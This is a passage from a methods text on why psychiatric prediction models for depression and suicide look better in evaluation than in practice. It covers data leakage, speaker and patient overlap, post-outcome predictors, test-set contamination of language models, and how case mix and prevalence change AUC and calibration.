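Suppose a study has 100 patients, 50 of them with the outcome, and 5,000 predictors that are pure noise. For each predictor, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. By chance alone, the 20 largest differences will be about 0.63 standard deviations each. A researcher picks those 20 predictors using all 100 patients, then sets aside 20 patients as a test set. Using the other 80 patients to determine each predictor's direction, the model adds the predictors that were higher in patients with the outcome and subtracts those that were lower.

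The test patients helped to produce those differences, so on average they show them at full size. The groups' total scores therefore lie about $0.63\sqrt{20} \approx 2.8$ standard deviations apart, and the AUC on the test set is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.98,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cross-validation among the other 80 patients gives about the same figure. The two scores agree, and both are wrong, because on new patients the AUC would be 0.5.

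Suppose the researcher instead sets the 20 patients aside first, picks the predictors using the remaining 80, and cross-validates the model on those 80. The cross-validated AUC is still close to 1, but the test AUC is about 0.5. The leak is as bad as before, but it is now confined to the development data, so it doesn't inflate the test AUC. Picking the predictors again within each round of cross-validation, as in nested cross-validation, removes the leak.

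Other steps taken before the split vary in how much harm they do. Scaling each predictor by the mean and standard deviation of all patients uses data from the test patients, but not their outcomes, and usually changes very little. Copying rare cases to balance the classes is much more dangerous, because copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets.

### Recognising the speaker instead of the depression

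Speech studies often cut each interview into short segments. Every segment carries its speaker's label, so a model that can recognise the speaker can get the label right without detecting depression. *Avoiding Dominance of Speaker Features in Speech-based Depression Detection* (Zuo and Mak, 2023) gives the extreme case of training data with one depressed speaker and one healthy speaker, where a depression detector is simply a speaker identifier. With more speakers, recognising voices is still easier than detecting depression, because voices differ in obvious ways and the signs of depression are subtle.

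Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this shortcut raises a model's score. They cut the speech of all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants into 6,545 segments of five consecutive utterances, leaving out the interviewer. They then chose 38 speakers at random, divided each speaker's segments in half, and used one half, 714 segments in total, as the test set for every experiment.

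Yeh and colleagues used two training sets. The first had 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers, none of whom were in the test. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused halves from the 38 test speakers. The amount of training data and the test were the same in both conditions, and only the overlap of speakers differed.

Most of the models start from Wav2Vec 2.0, a network already trained on large amounts of speech to turn audio into useful numbers. The "frozen" versions keep its weights fixed, while the "fine-tuned" versions adjust them for the depression task. The SLS variant combines the outputs of all the network's layers. XLSR-eGeMAPS joins a multilingual model related to Wav2Vec to standard acoustic measurements. The last column of the table shows how often the speaker could be identified in the overlap condition, where guessing would succeed 2.63% of the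 time.

| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, overlapping speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned, adversarial | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| SLS, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| SLS, fine-tuned, adversarial | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
| XLSR-eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

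Overlap between training and test patients raised the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model's accuracy by 39 percentage points. Without overlap, its accuracy was 58.74%, only four points better than giving every segment the same answer. One of the other models had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 both with and without overlap. A model would get exactly these scores if it assigned all 714 segments to the class that contains 391 of them.

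Adversarial training is meant to remove the shortcut. A second classifier learns to identify the speaker, while the training adjusts the main network to make that classifier fail. This narrowed the gap from 38.9 points to 32.4 for the Wav2Vec model but widened it slightly for SLS, from 28.0 to 29.9. The method left much of the speaker's identity in place, and it was still recoverable from the adversarial Wav2Vec model for two-thirds of segments.

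Yeh and colleagues conclude that the better a model identifies speakers, the better it does on overlapping speakers. That holds for XLSR-eGeMAPS, which could barely identify anyone and gained only eight points from the overlap. But the frozen Wav2Vec model identified speakers slightly better than the fine-tuned one and gained only 23 points, compared with 39 for the fine-tuned model. To benefit from the overlap, a model seems to need both information about identity and enough flexibility to attach a label to each voice.

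The overlap effect is far too large to be due to chance, although the accuracy on new speakers is imprecise because it comes from one random choice of 38 people. Accuracy is the safer measure in this study because several of the reported macro-F1 scores are higher than the same model's accuracy, which is impossible with two classes.

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues tested a much simpler model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new recording the label of the most similar recordings in the training data. When the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data, sensitivity rose from 0.42 to 0.60 and specificity stayed at 0.68, averaged over 50 runs. Because most of the recordings came from people who were not depressed, accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, and a reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed the leak.

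### Splitting visits and splitting people

Health records have the same problem. Two visits a week apart by the same patient share almost all of their recorded history, and if a suicide attempt follows within 90 days of both, they also share the same label.

When researchers split data by visit, very few test patients are completely absent from the training data. Suppose a patient has five visits and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all visits to training. If one of the five is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%.

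Researchers compared splitting by visit with splitting by person on 1,518,968 outpatient mental health visits to seven US health systems between January 2012 and June 2015. They built models to predict a suicide attempt within 90 days, then checked them on 4,286,495 visits from October 2015 to September 2017. A random forest had a test AUC of 0.95 when the data were split by visit, but an AUC of 0.84 on the later visits. When the data were split by person, a random forest and a logistic regression both had test AUCs between 0.85 and 0.87, and AUCs of 0.85 on the later visits.

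The error looks even worse at a threshold a clinic might use. When the visit-split forest flagged the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, it caught an estimated 48% of the visits that preceded an attempt in the test, but only 19% in the later period. With the person-level split, the test estimates were between 15% and 20%, and the later figures were between 17% and 19%.

The leak invalidated the estimate of how well the forest would perform, but it did little damage to the model itself. The forest's later AUC of 0.84 is almost as good as that of the models built with a person-level split.

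A random forest is especially prone to learning individual patients' outcomes because each tree keeps dividing the visits into smaller groups. Several visits by one patient tend to land in the same small group, so the risk the tree assigns to that group largely reflects what happened to that patient. Logistic regression is much less prone to this because it gives each predictor a single weight for all patients. It can't learn one patient's outcome without changing the predictions for every other patient with similar records.

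Flexible models may not be much better than logistic regression at predicting suicide attempts. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compares several methods of predicting an attempt within 30 days of a specialist mental health visit. On the same validation data, the AUC was 0.855 for a random forest, 0.858 for logistic regression and 0.860 for a neural network, and the best combination of methods reached 0.866. If a random forest beats logistic regression by 0.10 in AUC on similar data, the researchers should check how they split the visits before accepting the result.

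Splitting data by person has almost no drawbacks. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, a study of Swedish registry data, put all of a patient's visits in either the training set or the test set. The training set had 433,024 visits by 100,964 patients, and the test set had 108,276 visits by 25,241 patients.

### A leak that stops at the development data

In the experiments on speakers and visits, the leak reached the test set. Testing on new speakers revealed it in the first case, and testing on later visits revealed it in the second. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, deliberately confined the leak to cross-validation. They set aside 20% of the DAIC-WOZ participants as a proper test set and used the rest for cross-validation, with models that estimated the PHQ-8 total from single utterances of 10 to 30 seconds. They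 divided the cross-validation groups by person in one version and by utterance in the other, so in the second version the same people appeared in the groups used for training and for scoring.

They measured the average error in PHQ-8 points and $R^2$, the share of the variation in PHQ-8 totals that a model explains. A model that always predicts the average total of the people it is scored on has an $R^2$ of zero, and a worse model has a negative $R^2$. The table shows the audio model's averages over 25 runs.

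| Groups divided by | Error, cross-validation | Error, new people | $R^2$, cross-validation | $R^2$, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.98 | 5.00 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Utterance | 3.60 | 5.37 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

Dividing the data by person produced similar errors in cross-validation and on the test set, and the model clearly didn't work. The same design seemed modestly successful in cross-validation when the data were divided by utterance, but it failed on the test set.

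This time the leak also harmed the model, raising its error on new people from 5.00 to 5.37. The likely reason is that training continued until the cross-validation error stopped falling. Learning to recognise voices kept lowering that error, so training went on after the model had stopped learning anything useful about depression.

The leak had a smaller effect on a model that used only the words. Its cross-validation error fell from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference that could be due to chance. A few sentences of transcript presumably identify a speaker less well than the sound of a voice does. The effect on a model that used both sound and words was in between, with its error falling from 4.90 to 4.06.

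Danylenko and Unold also compared their models with a rule that predicts the average PHQ-8 total of the training data for everyone. They conclude that, without leakage, their models consistently did worse than this rule. On the test set, however, their audio model did slightly better than the rule, which had an error of 5.15 and an $R^2$ of −0.10. The audio model's error was 0.15 points lower on a 24-point scale, which is too small a difference to be of clinical use.

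Danylenko and Unold reviewed 66 papers that estimated depression severity from DAIC-WOZ. They found the same people in the training and evaluation data in 6 papers (9%), and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell, so the share with this fault could be anywhere from 9% to 33%. Only 20 of the 66 papers gave results on a held-out test set, so in most cases a leak at the development stage would have gone unnoticed.

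Sha and colleagues give a higher figure for studies that detect depression from audio, judging that 12 of 25 had data leakage or were at high risk of it. Some of those judgements rest on weak evidence. For two of the 12, the only stated reason is that the training and validation curves matched "suspiciously".

Leakage also doesn't explain why some of the 25 studies report better results than others. Sha and colleagues list each study's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average is 0.57 for the 12 studies with suspected leakage and 0.56 for the other 13. Some of the 13 may have had leakage that doesn't show in the published methods, or their scores may have risen as much from choosing the best model on a small sample.

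Zuo and Mak's results also show that a gap can remain without speaker overlap. They used the official DAIC-WOZ splits, which share no speakers, and designed their model to filter out information about speaker identity. Compared with a plain classifier, the full model raised the average macro-F1 over 20 runs from 0.710 to 0.805 on the development split and from 0.500 to 0.601 on the test set. The gap stayed at about 0.20. Zuo and Mak suspect a serious mismatch between the people in the two splits. They also used the development score to decide when to stop training, which would have inflated it.

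When no speaker appears in both the training and test data, some researchers find almost no detectable signal. Sha and colleagues tested several methods on 773 people with a depression score in Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from US specialty clinics. The best of their simple models, a logistic regression, had a Youden's J of 0.08 for depression, which is hard to distinguish from chance. However, the model used only eleven acoustic measurements, so the result does not rule out a signal in longer or more natural speech.

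### Predictors from after the outcome

A subject-disjoint split does not stop a model from using information recorded after the event it is meant to predict. Suppose a hospital treats a patient for an overdose and enters a diagnosis of depression the same day. If researchers extract that day's codes along with the earlier ones, their model will predict the overdose partly from its consequences. The same thing happens for the test patients, and for patients at any other hospital whose records are extracted in the same way, so testing on new patients alone will not reveal the leak. To reveal it, the researchers would have to run the model at the moment of the visit, with only the information then on file.

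A subtler version comes from how researchers choose cases. In a case-control design, they compare people who attempted suicide with people who did not, and often use each attempter's record up to shortly before the attempt. The model learns to distinguish records that end just before a crisis from records that end on an ordinary day. A clinician seeing a patient doesn't know which kind of record it is. *An Efficient Landmark Model for Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2023) calls this temporal bias and cites earlier work showing that it can inflate apparent effects and make a model unsuitable for real prediction. Models trained on visits typically avoid this bias, because each visit is a moment when someone might ask for a prediction.

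The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found faults of this kind in published models, including unclear prediction times, badly timed predictors, and a failure to account for repeated visits by the same people.

### Questions that give away the answer

In interview data, the interviewer's questions can contain information about the label. Ellie, the on-screen interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, has a fixed stock of 191 prompts, according to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026). The fixed stock was meant to make the interviews consistent, but a hidden operator chose each prompt after hearing what the person had said. Someone who mentions a past diagnosis is likely to be asked about it.

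In *On the Validity of Using the Therapist's prompts* (2024), Burdisso and colleagues tested whether these choices reveal who is depressed. They trained some models only on Ellie's prompts and others only on the participants' answers. According to Danylenko and Unold's summary, the models trained on Ellie's prompts did as well as the others or better.

Burdisso and colleagues also looked at the keywords each kind of model had learned. The prompt model concentrated on a few short stretches, mostly late in the interview, where Ellie asks more personal questions about mental health. The answer model used evidence from the whole interview.

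This shortcut works equally well in the training, development and test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, because a human operator chose the questions in all of them, so testing on the official split can't reveal it. Of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold reviewed, 28 used the interviewer's words as model input and another 17 did not make clear whether they had. Among the five papers documented well enough for a full review, the lowest errors all came from models that used the interviewer's words. One of those errors, 3.66 points, was on the held-out test set, so a low test error doesn't rule out a leak that is present in the whole dataset.

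Whether the prompts count as leakage depends on how people will use the model. If software runs the interview from a fixed list of questions, the questions won't reflect an operator's judgement, so the score is misleading. If a clinician runs it, the follow-up questions will be available, but the model's predictions may repeat what the clinician already suspects.

### Test material in a language model's training data

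Researchers increasingly give interview transcripts to large language models, which have been trained on large amounts of text. If that text included the transcripts and their labels, the model was trained on the answers before the study began. Splitting the patients carefully can't undo that exposure, which may cover both the development and test interviews.

The evidence on this comes from general language tests, not from mental health. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately mixed test questions into the training text, and the models memorised and used them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that larger models are more sensitive to this. It also describes experiments in which masked or altered copies of test items raised scores almost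 as much as clean data of the same kind. A published paper in the training text that quotes part of a patient's transcript, or paraphrases it, might therefore raise a model's score too.

None of this shows how large the effect is for clinical interviews. Hospital records that never leave a secure system are much less likely to have entered a model's training data than a research collection that has circulated for a decade. The most convincing check is to test the model on interviews recorded after its training data were collected.

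### When the model will follow patients it already knows

Some models are built to monitor the same people over time, and testing them only on patients absent from the training data can be inappropriate. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the general principle in its title. A model intended for new patients should be tested on patients it was not trained on. But if a clinic will collect a month of data from each patient before relying on the predictions, a test that withholds that month will make the model look worse than it is.

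The paper led to a published exchange in which Little, Varoquaux and Saeb gave their views on how to divide the data. Little headed his part "an important problem that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix". A model can learn to recognise people even when the split is subject-disjoint, although this won't raise its score on the test patients. The fine-tuned Wav2Vec model still detected depression poorly when tested on new speakers, with an accuracy of 58.74%.

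*Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning* describes a model for known patients. For four weeks after leaving hospital, 78 adolescents answered short daily surveys, which produced 1,621 observations. The model predicts whether a person will have suicidal thoughts the next day. Its predictors include the person's average on each risk factor over the previous days and how far the latest score is from that average. The cross-validated AUC was 0.86.

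A model can use a person's own past in this way without leakage, because that past would be available when the model makes its forecast. Later answers would not be available, but if researchers split a person's days at random between training and testing, the model can learn from Thursday's answers and then "forecast" Wednesday's. A fair test trains the model on earlier days and scores it on later ones.

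A high AUC can be less useful than it seems. Suppose half of a group has suicidal thoughts on 60% of days and the other half on 5% of days. A model that gives everyone in the same half the same risk every day has an AUC of 0.81 over all the days combined. It separates the people who are often at risk from those who rarely are, but it doesn't identify the days on which a person is more likely to have suicidal thoughts, which is the purpose of a daily forecast. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with each person's own earlier average, or by calculating the AUC separately within each person.

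Yeh and colleagues describe their overlap condition as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic already has earlier recordings of the patient. The simulation is much easier than real repeated diagnosis because each participant gave only one interview, so the training and test segments come from the same conversation and have the same label. A patient who returns after six months may have recovered, but a model that had only learned to associate her voice with the label "depressed" would still classify her as depressed. This error cannot be detected in a data set where no participant's label changes.

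## How recruitment and population differences change discrimination

A model with no leakage or overfitting can still rank new patients less accurately than those in the development data. The AUC depends on how much the patients in a sample differ from one another, which is largely determined by how they were recruited.

### How a sample gets its patients

Few psychiatric samples are drawn at random from the people a clinic would use the model on. Specialist clinics see patients whom another doctor thought ill enough to refer. Volunteers for a speech or smartphone study have to be well enough and interested enough to take part. Drug trials often require a minimum symptom score and exclude people at high risk of suicide. Some diagnostic studies compare severely ill patients with healthy people and leave out everyone in between.

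Selective recruitment changes how widely patients vary and can also change how a predictor relates to the outcome. For example, a ward might admit people either because they have attempted suicide before or because their current symptoms are very severe. Patients without a past attempt were admitted for severe symptoms, so they are at high risk too. Unless the model also includes a measure of severity, a past attempt will be a weaker predictor on this ward than in the surrounding town.

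A random split happens after all this selection, so the selection affects both parts of the data and can go unnoticed when they are compared. For example, *Integrating thyroid function and psychometric profiles for lifetime suicide-attempt risk stratification* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to identify which patients with bipolar disorder had ever attempted suicide. All 1,124 patients came from one department of a psychiatric hospital in Hefei, China, and 352 had made an attempt. A random forest with 20 predictors had a cross-validated AUC of 0.962. Zhang and colleagues state that overfitting was "ruled out" because the AUC on the training folds was almost the same, at 0.964.

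That comparison is weak evidence even about overfitting. A random forest usually scores close to 1 on the patients used to fit it, so 0.964 may itself come from an inner cross-validation loop. The researchers also seem to have used all the patients to pick the 20 predictors from 32 candidates before making the folds. Any resulting leak would raise both scores, but it is probably small because there were 352 attempts and only 32 candidates.

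The bigger problem is that every fold has the same recruitment and record-keeping. All 352 patients with an attempt had suicidal ideation on record, compared with 358 of the other 772 (46%). That yes-or-no item alone has an AUC of 0.77. Staff who record a past attempt may well also record suicidal thoughts, which would make the item partly a restatement of the outcome. In an emergency service where nearly every patient has suicidal thoughts, the item would barely distinguish patients with an attempt from those without.

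Zhang and colleagues excluded 87 of the 1,211 patients they screened because their records were too sparse or their history of suicide attempts was uncertain. Those patients were probably some of the hardest to classify, and a clinic using the model couldn't leave them out. The outcome is any attempt in the patient's life, so a high hopelessness score may be a consequence of an attempt years earlier, and close agreement between the cross-validation folds doesn't rule this out.

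The researchers acknowledge much of this. They warn against using the model for individual patients until someone has tested it prospectively, but they also call their cross-validation external validation.

### Three ways for a population to differ

Let $x$ be a patient's characteristics and $y$ the outcome. The population is then a joint distribution, which factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

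Changing different factors gives three kinds of shift.

- *Covariate shift* is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A model of suicide attempts moves from a psychiatric ward to general practice, where far fewer patients have a past attempt, but a given history carries the same risk in both places.
- *Prevalence shift* is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Half of the speakers in a research sample are depressed, compared with one in ten in a general practice, but depressed people sound the same in both.
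- *Concept shift* is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. One hospital telephones every patient in the week after an overdose and another doesn't. If the calls prevent some later attempts, the same medical record means a lower risk at the first hospital.

These categories overlap. A covariate shift usually also changes prevalence, because a sample with fewer high-risk patients has fewer events. A prevalence shift changes $p(y\mid x)$, because the same voice is less likely to belong to a depressed person where depression is rare.

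*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) proposes using the direction of causation to tell whether a change in case mix will affect a model's AUC or its calibration. In many prognostic tasks, patients' characteristics help to cause the outcome, so a different case mix means a different distribution of characteristics, $p(x)$. The model then stays calibrated, but its AUC changes. In many diagnostic tasks, the illness causes the characteristics, as when depression slows a person's speech. A different case mix then means a different distribution of the outcome, $p(y)$, which changes calibration but not the AUC.

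Some real models fit neither description. In the Hefei study, a patient's schooling probably came before the attempt, while current hopelessness may have come after it.

### How a correct model can lose discrimination

The effect of covariate shift on the AUC has a simple formula when the outcome is rare. Suppose a single predictor $x$, such as a symptom score, is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the log-odds of the outcome rise by $b$ for each extra point.

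1. Because the outcome is rare, a person's risk is almost proportional to $e^{bx}$.
2. Multiplying the normal curve by $e^{bx}$ gives the distribution of scores among people who have the outcome. It is another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of $\mu + bs^2$.
3. People without the outcome make up nearly the whole population, so their mean is still about $\mu$.
4. The difference between a random person with the outcome and a random person without it therefore has a mean of $bs^2$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$.

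The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{bs^2}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{bs}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

In the table, $b$ stays at 1 and only the spread of the scores changes. The middle column compares the odds of the outcome for a person one standard deviation above the average with the odds for a person one standard deviation below it.

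| Spread $s$ | Ratio of odds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.92 |

If a model were built where $s$ is 1.5 and tested where $s$ is 0.75, its AUC would fall from 0.86 to 0.70 because the new patients are more alike. Refitting the model would not help, because every risk it predicts is already right.

The AUC depends only on the product $bs$, so halving the effect of the predictor lowers it as much as halving the spread. The calibration slope distinguishes the two explanations, because it stays at 1 if the spread has halved but falls to 0.5 if the effect has halved. In the second case, the model's predictions are much too extreme.

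Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the same formula from a different assumption. They assumed that the predictor is normally distributed both in people with the outcome and in people without it, with the same variance in each group, so the outcome does not have to be rare. For a model with many predictors, the linear predictor (the model's log-odds score for each patient) replaces $x$.

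When tested on 9,298 patients admitted with a heart attack, the formula gave an AUC of 0.855 for a model of death within 30 days with more than 30 predictors, close to the observed 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 compared with an observed 0.759, probably because age is further from a normal distribution than a sum of many predictors.

### Severe cases against healthy controls

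Comparing very ill patients with healthy people maximizes the spread of severity. For example, a voice measure might rise steadily with the severity of depression and have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Its average might be 0 in healthy people, 0.5 in people with some symptoms but no diagnosis, 1 in moderate depression and 2 in severe depression.

The AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$ for distinguishing severely depressed people from healthy people, 0.76 for moderately depressed people from healthy people, and 0.64 for moderately depressed people from those with some symptoms. A clinic mostly needs the last and hardest of these comparisons, because few people need software to tell severe depression from good health.

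A depression study could introduce what researchers who study diagnostic tests call spectrum bias by recruiting only patients with PHQ-8 totals above 15 and controls with totals below 5, which excludes everyone near the cut-off of 10. The two groups may also differ in medication or in the room where staff recorded them, and a model can learn those differences instead of the illness.

Trial exclusions usually lower the AUC. A trial that requires a minimum severity and excludes the most suicidal patients removes patients from both ends of the severity distribution, so a model can score lower in the trial than it would in an ordinary clinic.

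### What prevalence changes

Prevalence alone does not affect the AUC, because each pair in the calculation contains one person with the outcome and one without, however common the outcome is. But prevalence greatly affects how likely a person with a positive result is to have the outcome.

A test's positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if half of 1,000 people are depressed, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 flags 400 of the 500 depressed people and 100 of the 500 others, so its positive predictive value is 80%. If only 2% are depressed, it flags 16 of the 20 depressed people and 196 of the 980 others, so its positive predictive value is 16 out of 212, or about 7.5%.

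A change in prevalence makes everyone's predicted odds wrong by the same factor. A model trained on a sample with 50% prevalence may correctly give someone in that sample a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. At 2% prevalence, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.02/0.98, which lowers the risk to 7.5%. Shifting the model's intercept applies this correction to everyone. The shift requires only the new prevalence, but it assumes that depressed people have the same characteristics in both populations, and that people who are not depressed do too.

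That assumption is often wrong. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for data from several centres or studies, warns that places with very different prevalence may also have a different case mix. A practice with fewer depressed patients may also have milder cases, which will lower the AUC.

### Case-control sampling and the landmark design

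Researchers using health records often choose patients by outcome, taking everyone who attempted suicide and a few controls for each. If they draw the controls at random, this sampling changes only the prevalence, which they can correct with weights, and doesn't distort the AUC.

A case-control sample can overstate discrimination when attempters' records stop just before the attempt, a problem called time bias. Suppose 40% of attempters visit an emergency department in the week before an attempt, and 1% of other people do so in any given week. In a case-control sample with records that end at the attempt, "emergency visit in the past week" has an AUC of 0.70. But a clinic must predict without knowing when an attempt will come. On a random day in the six months before an attempt, only about 2.5% of attempters would have had an emergency visit in the past week, and the AUC would be 0.51.

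The landmark design removes this bias by choosing the prediction date without reference to the outcome. *An Efficient Landmark Model for Prediction of Suicide Attempts* used records from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, with one visit picked at random for each patient. The predictors came only from the record up to that visit, and the outcome was a new self-harm code in the next 6, 12 or 18 months. The outcome excluded codes from the day after the visit, which might refer to something that had already happened.

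The researchers still sampled by outcome to save computing time. Among general outpatients, they trained on every visit that preceded self-harm and on one in twenty of the other visits, which they weighted by 20. This is safe because they had set the dates before sampling. They didn't build a case-control model on the same records, so the study shows how to avoid the bias but not how large it would have been.

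The table gives results for separate models built for three groups of patients. Each model uses two years of history to predict self-harm within six months, and the threshold in each group gives a specificity of 95%.

| Patients | AUC | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General outpatients | 0.929 | 0.02% | 0.70 | 0.3% |
| Psychiatric emergency patients | 0.739 | 1.62% | 0.30 | 9.1% |
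| Psychiatric inpatients | 0.784 | 1.51% | 0.36 | 10.0% |

The model with the highest AUC has by far the lowest positive predictive value. But flagged general outpatients have about 14 times the average risk, compared with about 6 times for patients flagged in the emergency group.

A difference in the spread of risk explains the AUCs better than the different rates of self-harm do, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. The researchers think the different rates probably explain why performance varied, which works for the predictive values. The general outpatients include people with no psychiatric history as well as people in psychiatric care, while everyone in the emergency group was ill enough to need a psychiatric assessment. If the formula $\Phi(bs/\sqrt{2})$ holds here, the log-odds of self-harm have a standard deviation of about 2.1 in general outpatients and 0.9 in emergency patients.

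Sample size is unlikely to be the reason. The prevalences imply roughly 240 events in the general group and 210 in the emergency group, so the two models had about the same number of events to learn from. An earlier random forest by Walsh and colleagues, which the landmark study cites, shows a similar pattern. Its AUC was 0.84 across a whole health system, 0.78 in the emergency department and 0.63 in inpatient psychiatry.

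### Dividing a gap into its parts

A model's AUC can fall in a new population even if its predicted risks are correct there. In 2010, Yvonne Vergouwe, Karel Moons and Ewout Steyerberg proposed a benchmark for estimating how much of a fall would occur even with correct predictions. The benchmark is the AUC expected among the new patients if the model's predicted risks were exactly right for them. Later papers call it the model-based concordance.

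It comes from the predicted risks alone. Take two patients with predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.2. If those risks are right, the probability that only the first has the outcome is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that only the second does is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. When exactly one of them has the outcome, then, the model ranks the pair correctly 0.48/0.56 = 86% of the time. Over all pairs of patients, with predicted risks $p_i$ and $p_j$ and half a point for ties,

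$$A_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j]}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)}.$$

For the seven people in the AUC example near the start, whose predicted risks ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, this gives 0.80. Their actual AUC was 0.75, but the difference is too small to be meaningful with only seven people. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a way to get the same figure by simulation. The method draws an outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, calculates the AUC, and repeats both steps at least 100 times.

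The division then has four steps:

1. Correct the development AUC for optimism, by cross-validation or the bootstrap. Call the result $A_D$.
2. Apply the unchanged model to the new patients and calculate $A_{\text{exp}}$ from its predictions. The case-mix part of the gap is $A_D - A_{\text{exp}}$.
3. Calculate the observed AUC in the same patients, $A_T$.
4. Assign the remainder, $A_{\text{exp}} - A_T$, to a changed relation between predictors and outcome.

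In a simulation from a thesis by van Klaveren, the method recovered a known answer. The outcome was the time to an event, so the simulation used a concordance index in place of the AUC. The index was 0.710 in development. When van Klaveren narrowed the range of patients by a tenth at each end, it fell to 0.677. When he also cut the predictor's coefficient from 3 to 2, it fell to 0.625. The benchmark was 0.678 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the outcomes. Of the total fall of 0.085, 0.032 came from case mix and 0.053 from the weaker effect.

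Changes in the spread and the coefficient can also cancel out. Nieboer and colleagues simulated new patients with a spread 1.5 times as wide and a coefficient two-thirds as large. The product $bs$ was unchanged, so the AUC stayed at 0.92. Comparing it with the benchmark of 0.96 revealed the smaller coefficient. In another simulation, the coefficient stayed the same and the spread shrank by a quarter. The AUC fell to 0.88, and the benchmark also fell.

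They used these simulations to examine a permutation test that other researchers had proposed for deciding whether a model carries over to a new setting. With samples of 200, the test indicated a problem in 39% of runs when the model was correct and the patients were just more alike, but in only 2% of runs when the predictor had weakened.

Nieboer and colleagues also applied the benchmark to real data on death after head injury. Their model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial they used to build it, and they tested it in 14 other studies. The table breaks down the change in AUC for four of those studies. It leaves out optimism, which should be small for a model with three predictors.

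| Study | Expected AUC | Observed AUC | Change from case mix | Change from the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| HIT II | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| PHARMOS | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| APOE | 0.73 | 0.85 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

The observed AUC fell by 0.03 in SLIN and 0.02 in HIT II, so the two results would look almost identical in a report that gave only that measure. In SLIN, the model performed about as well as it could. In HIT II, the patients were more varied, which should have made them easier to rank and raised the AUC, but it fell anyway.

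The fourth step covers the whole remainder, some of which may not reflect a changed relation. Sampling error in each observed AUC contributes to it, and overfitting can too. An overfitted model spreads its predicted risks too widely, which makes $A_{\text{exp}}$ too high and inflates the remainder. Correcting the development AUC doesn't fix this, so the researcher also has to shrink the predictions before calculating the benchmark, using a calibration slope estimated within the development data.

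In small centres, the observed AUC may be too noisy to split into components. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, replace it with an AUC calculated from recalibrated risks. They re-estimate the model's intercept and slope in each centre, pulling extreme values towards the average of all centres, and then apply the benchmark formula to the resulting risks. In simulated centres of 200 patients, the typical error was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary AUC. The method introduces some bias because it makes unusual centres look more typical than they are.

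A head-injury model built in European hospitals had an expected AUC of 0.85 there. In hospitals elsewhere, its expected AUC was 0.83 on the original predictions and 0.78 after recalibration. Case mix therefore accounts for 0.02 of the fall, and poor calibration for the other 0.05.

### How different the new patients are

A small performance gap is reassuring only if the new patients differ from the development patients. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose measuring this difference before looking at performance. They fit a "membership model" that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which sample each patient came from. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the samples are nearly interchangeable, and the external test is a test of reproducibility. They also compare the mean and standard deviation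 of the linear predictor in the two samples.

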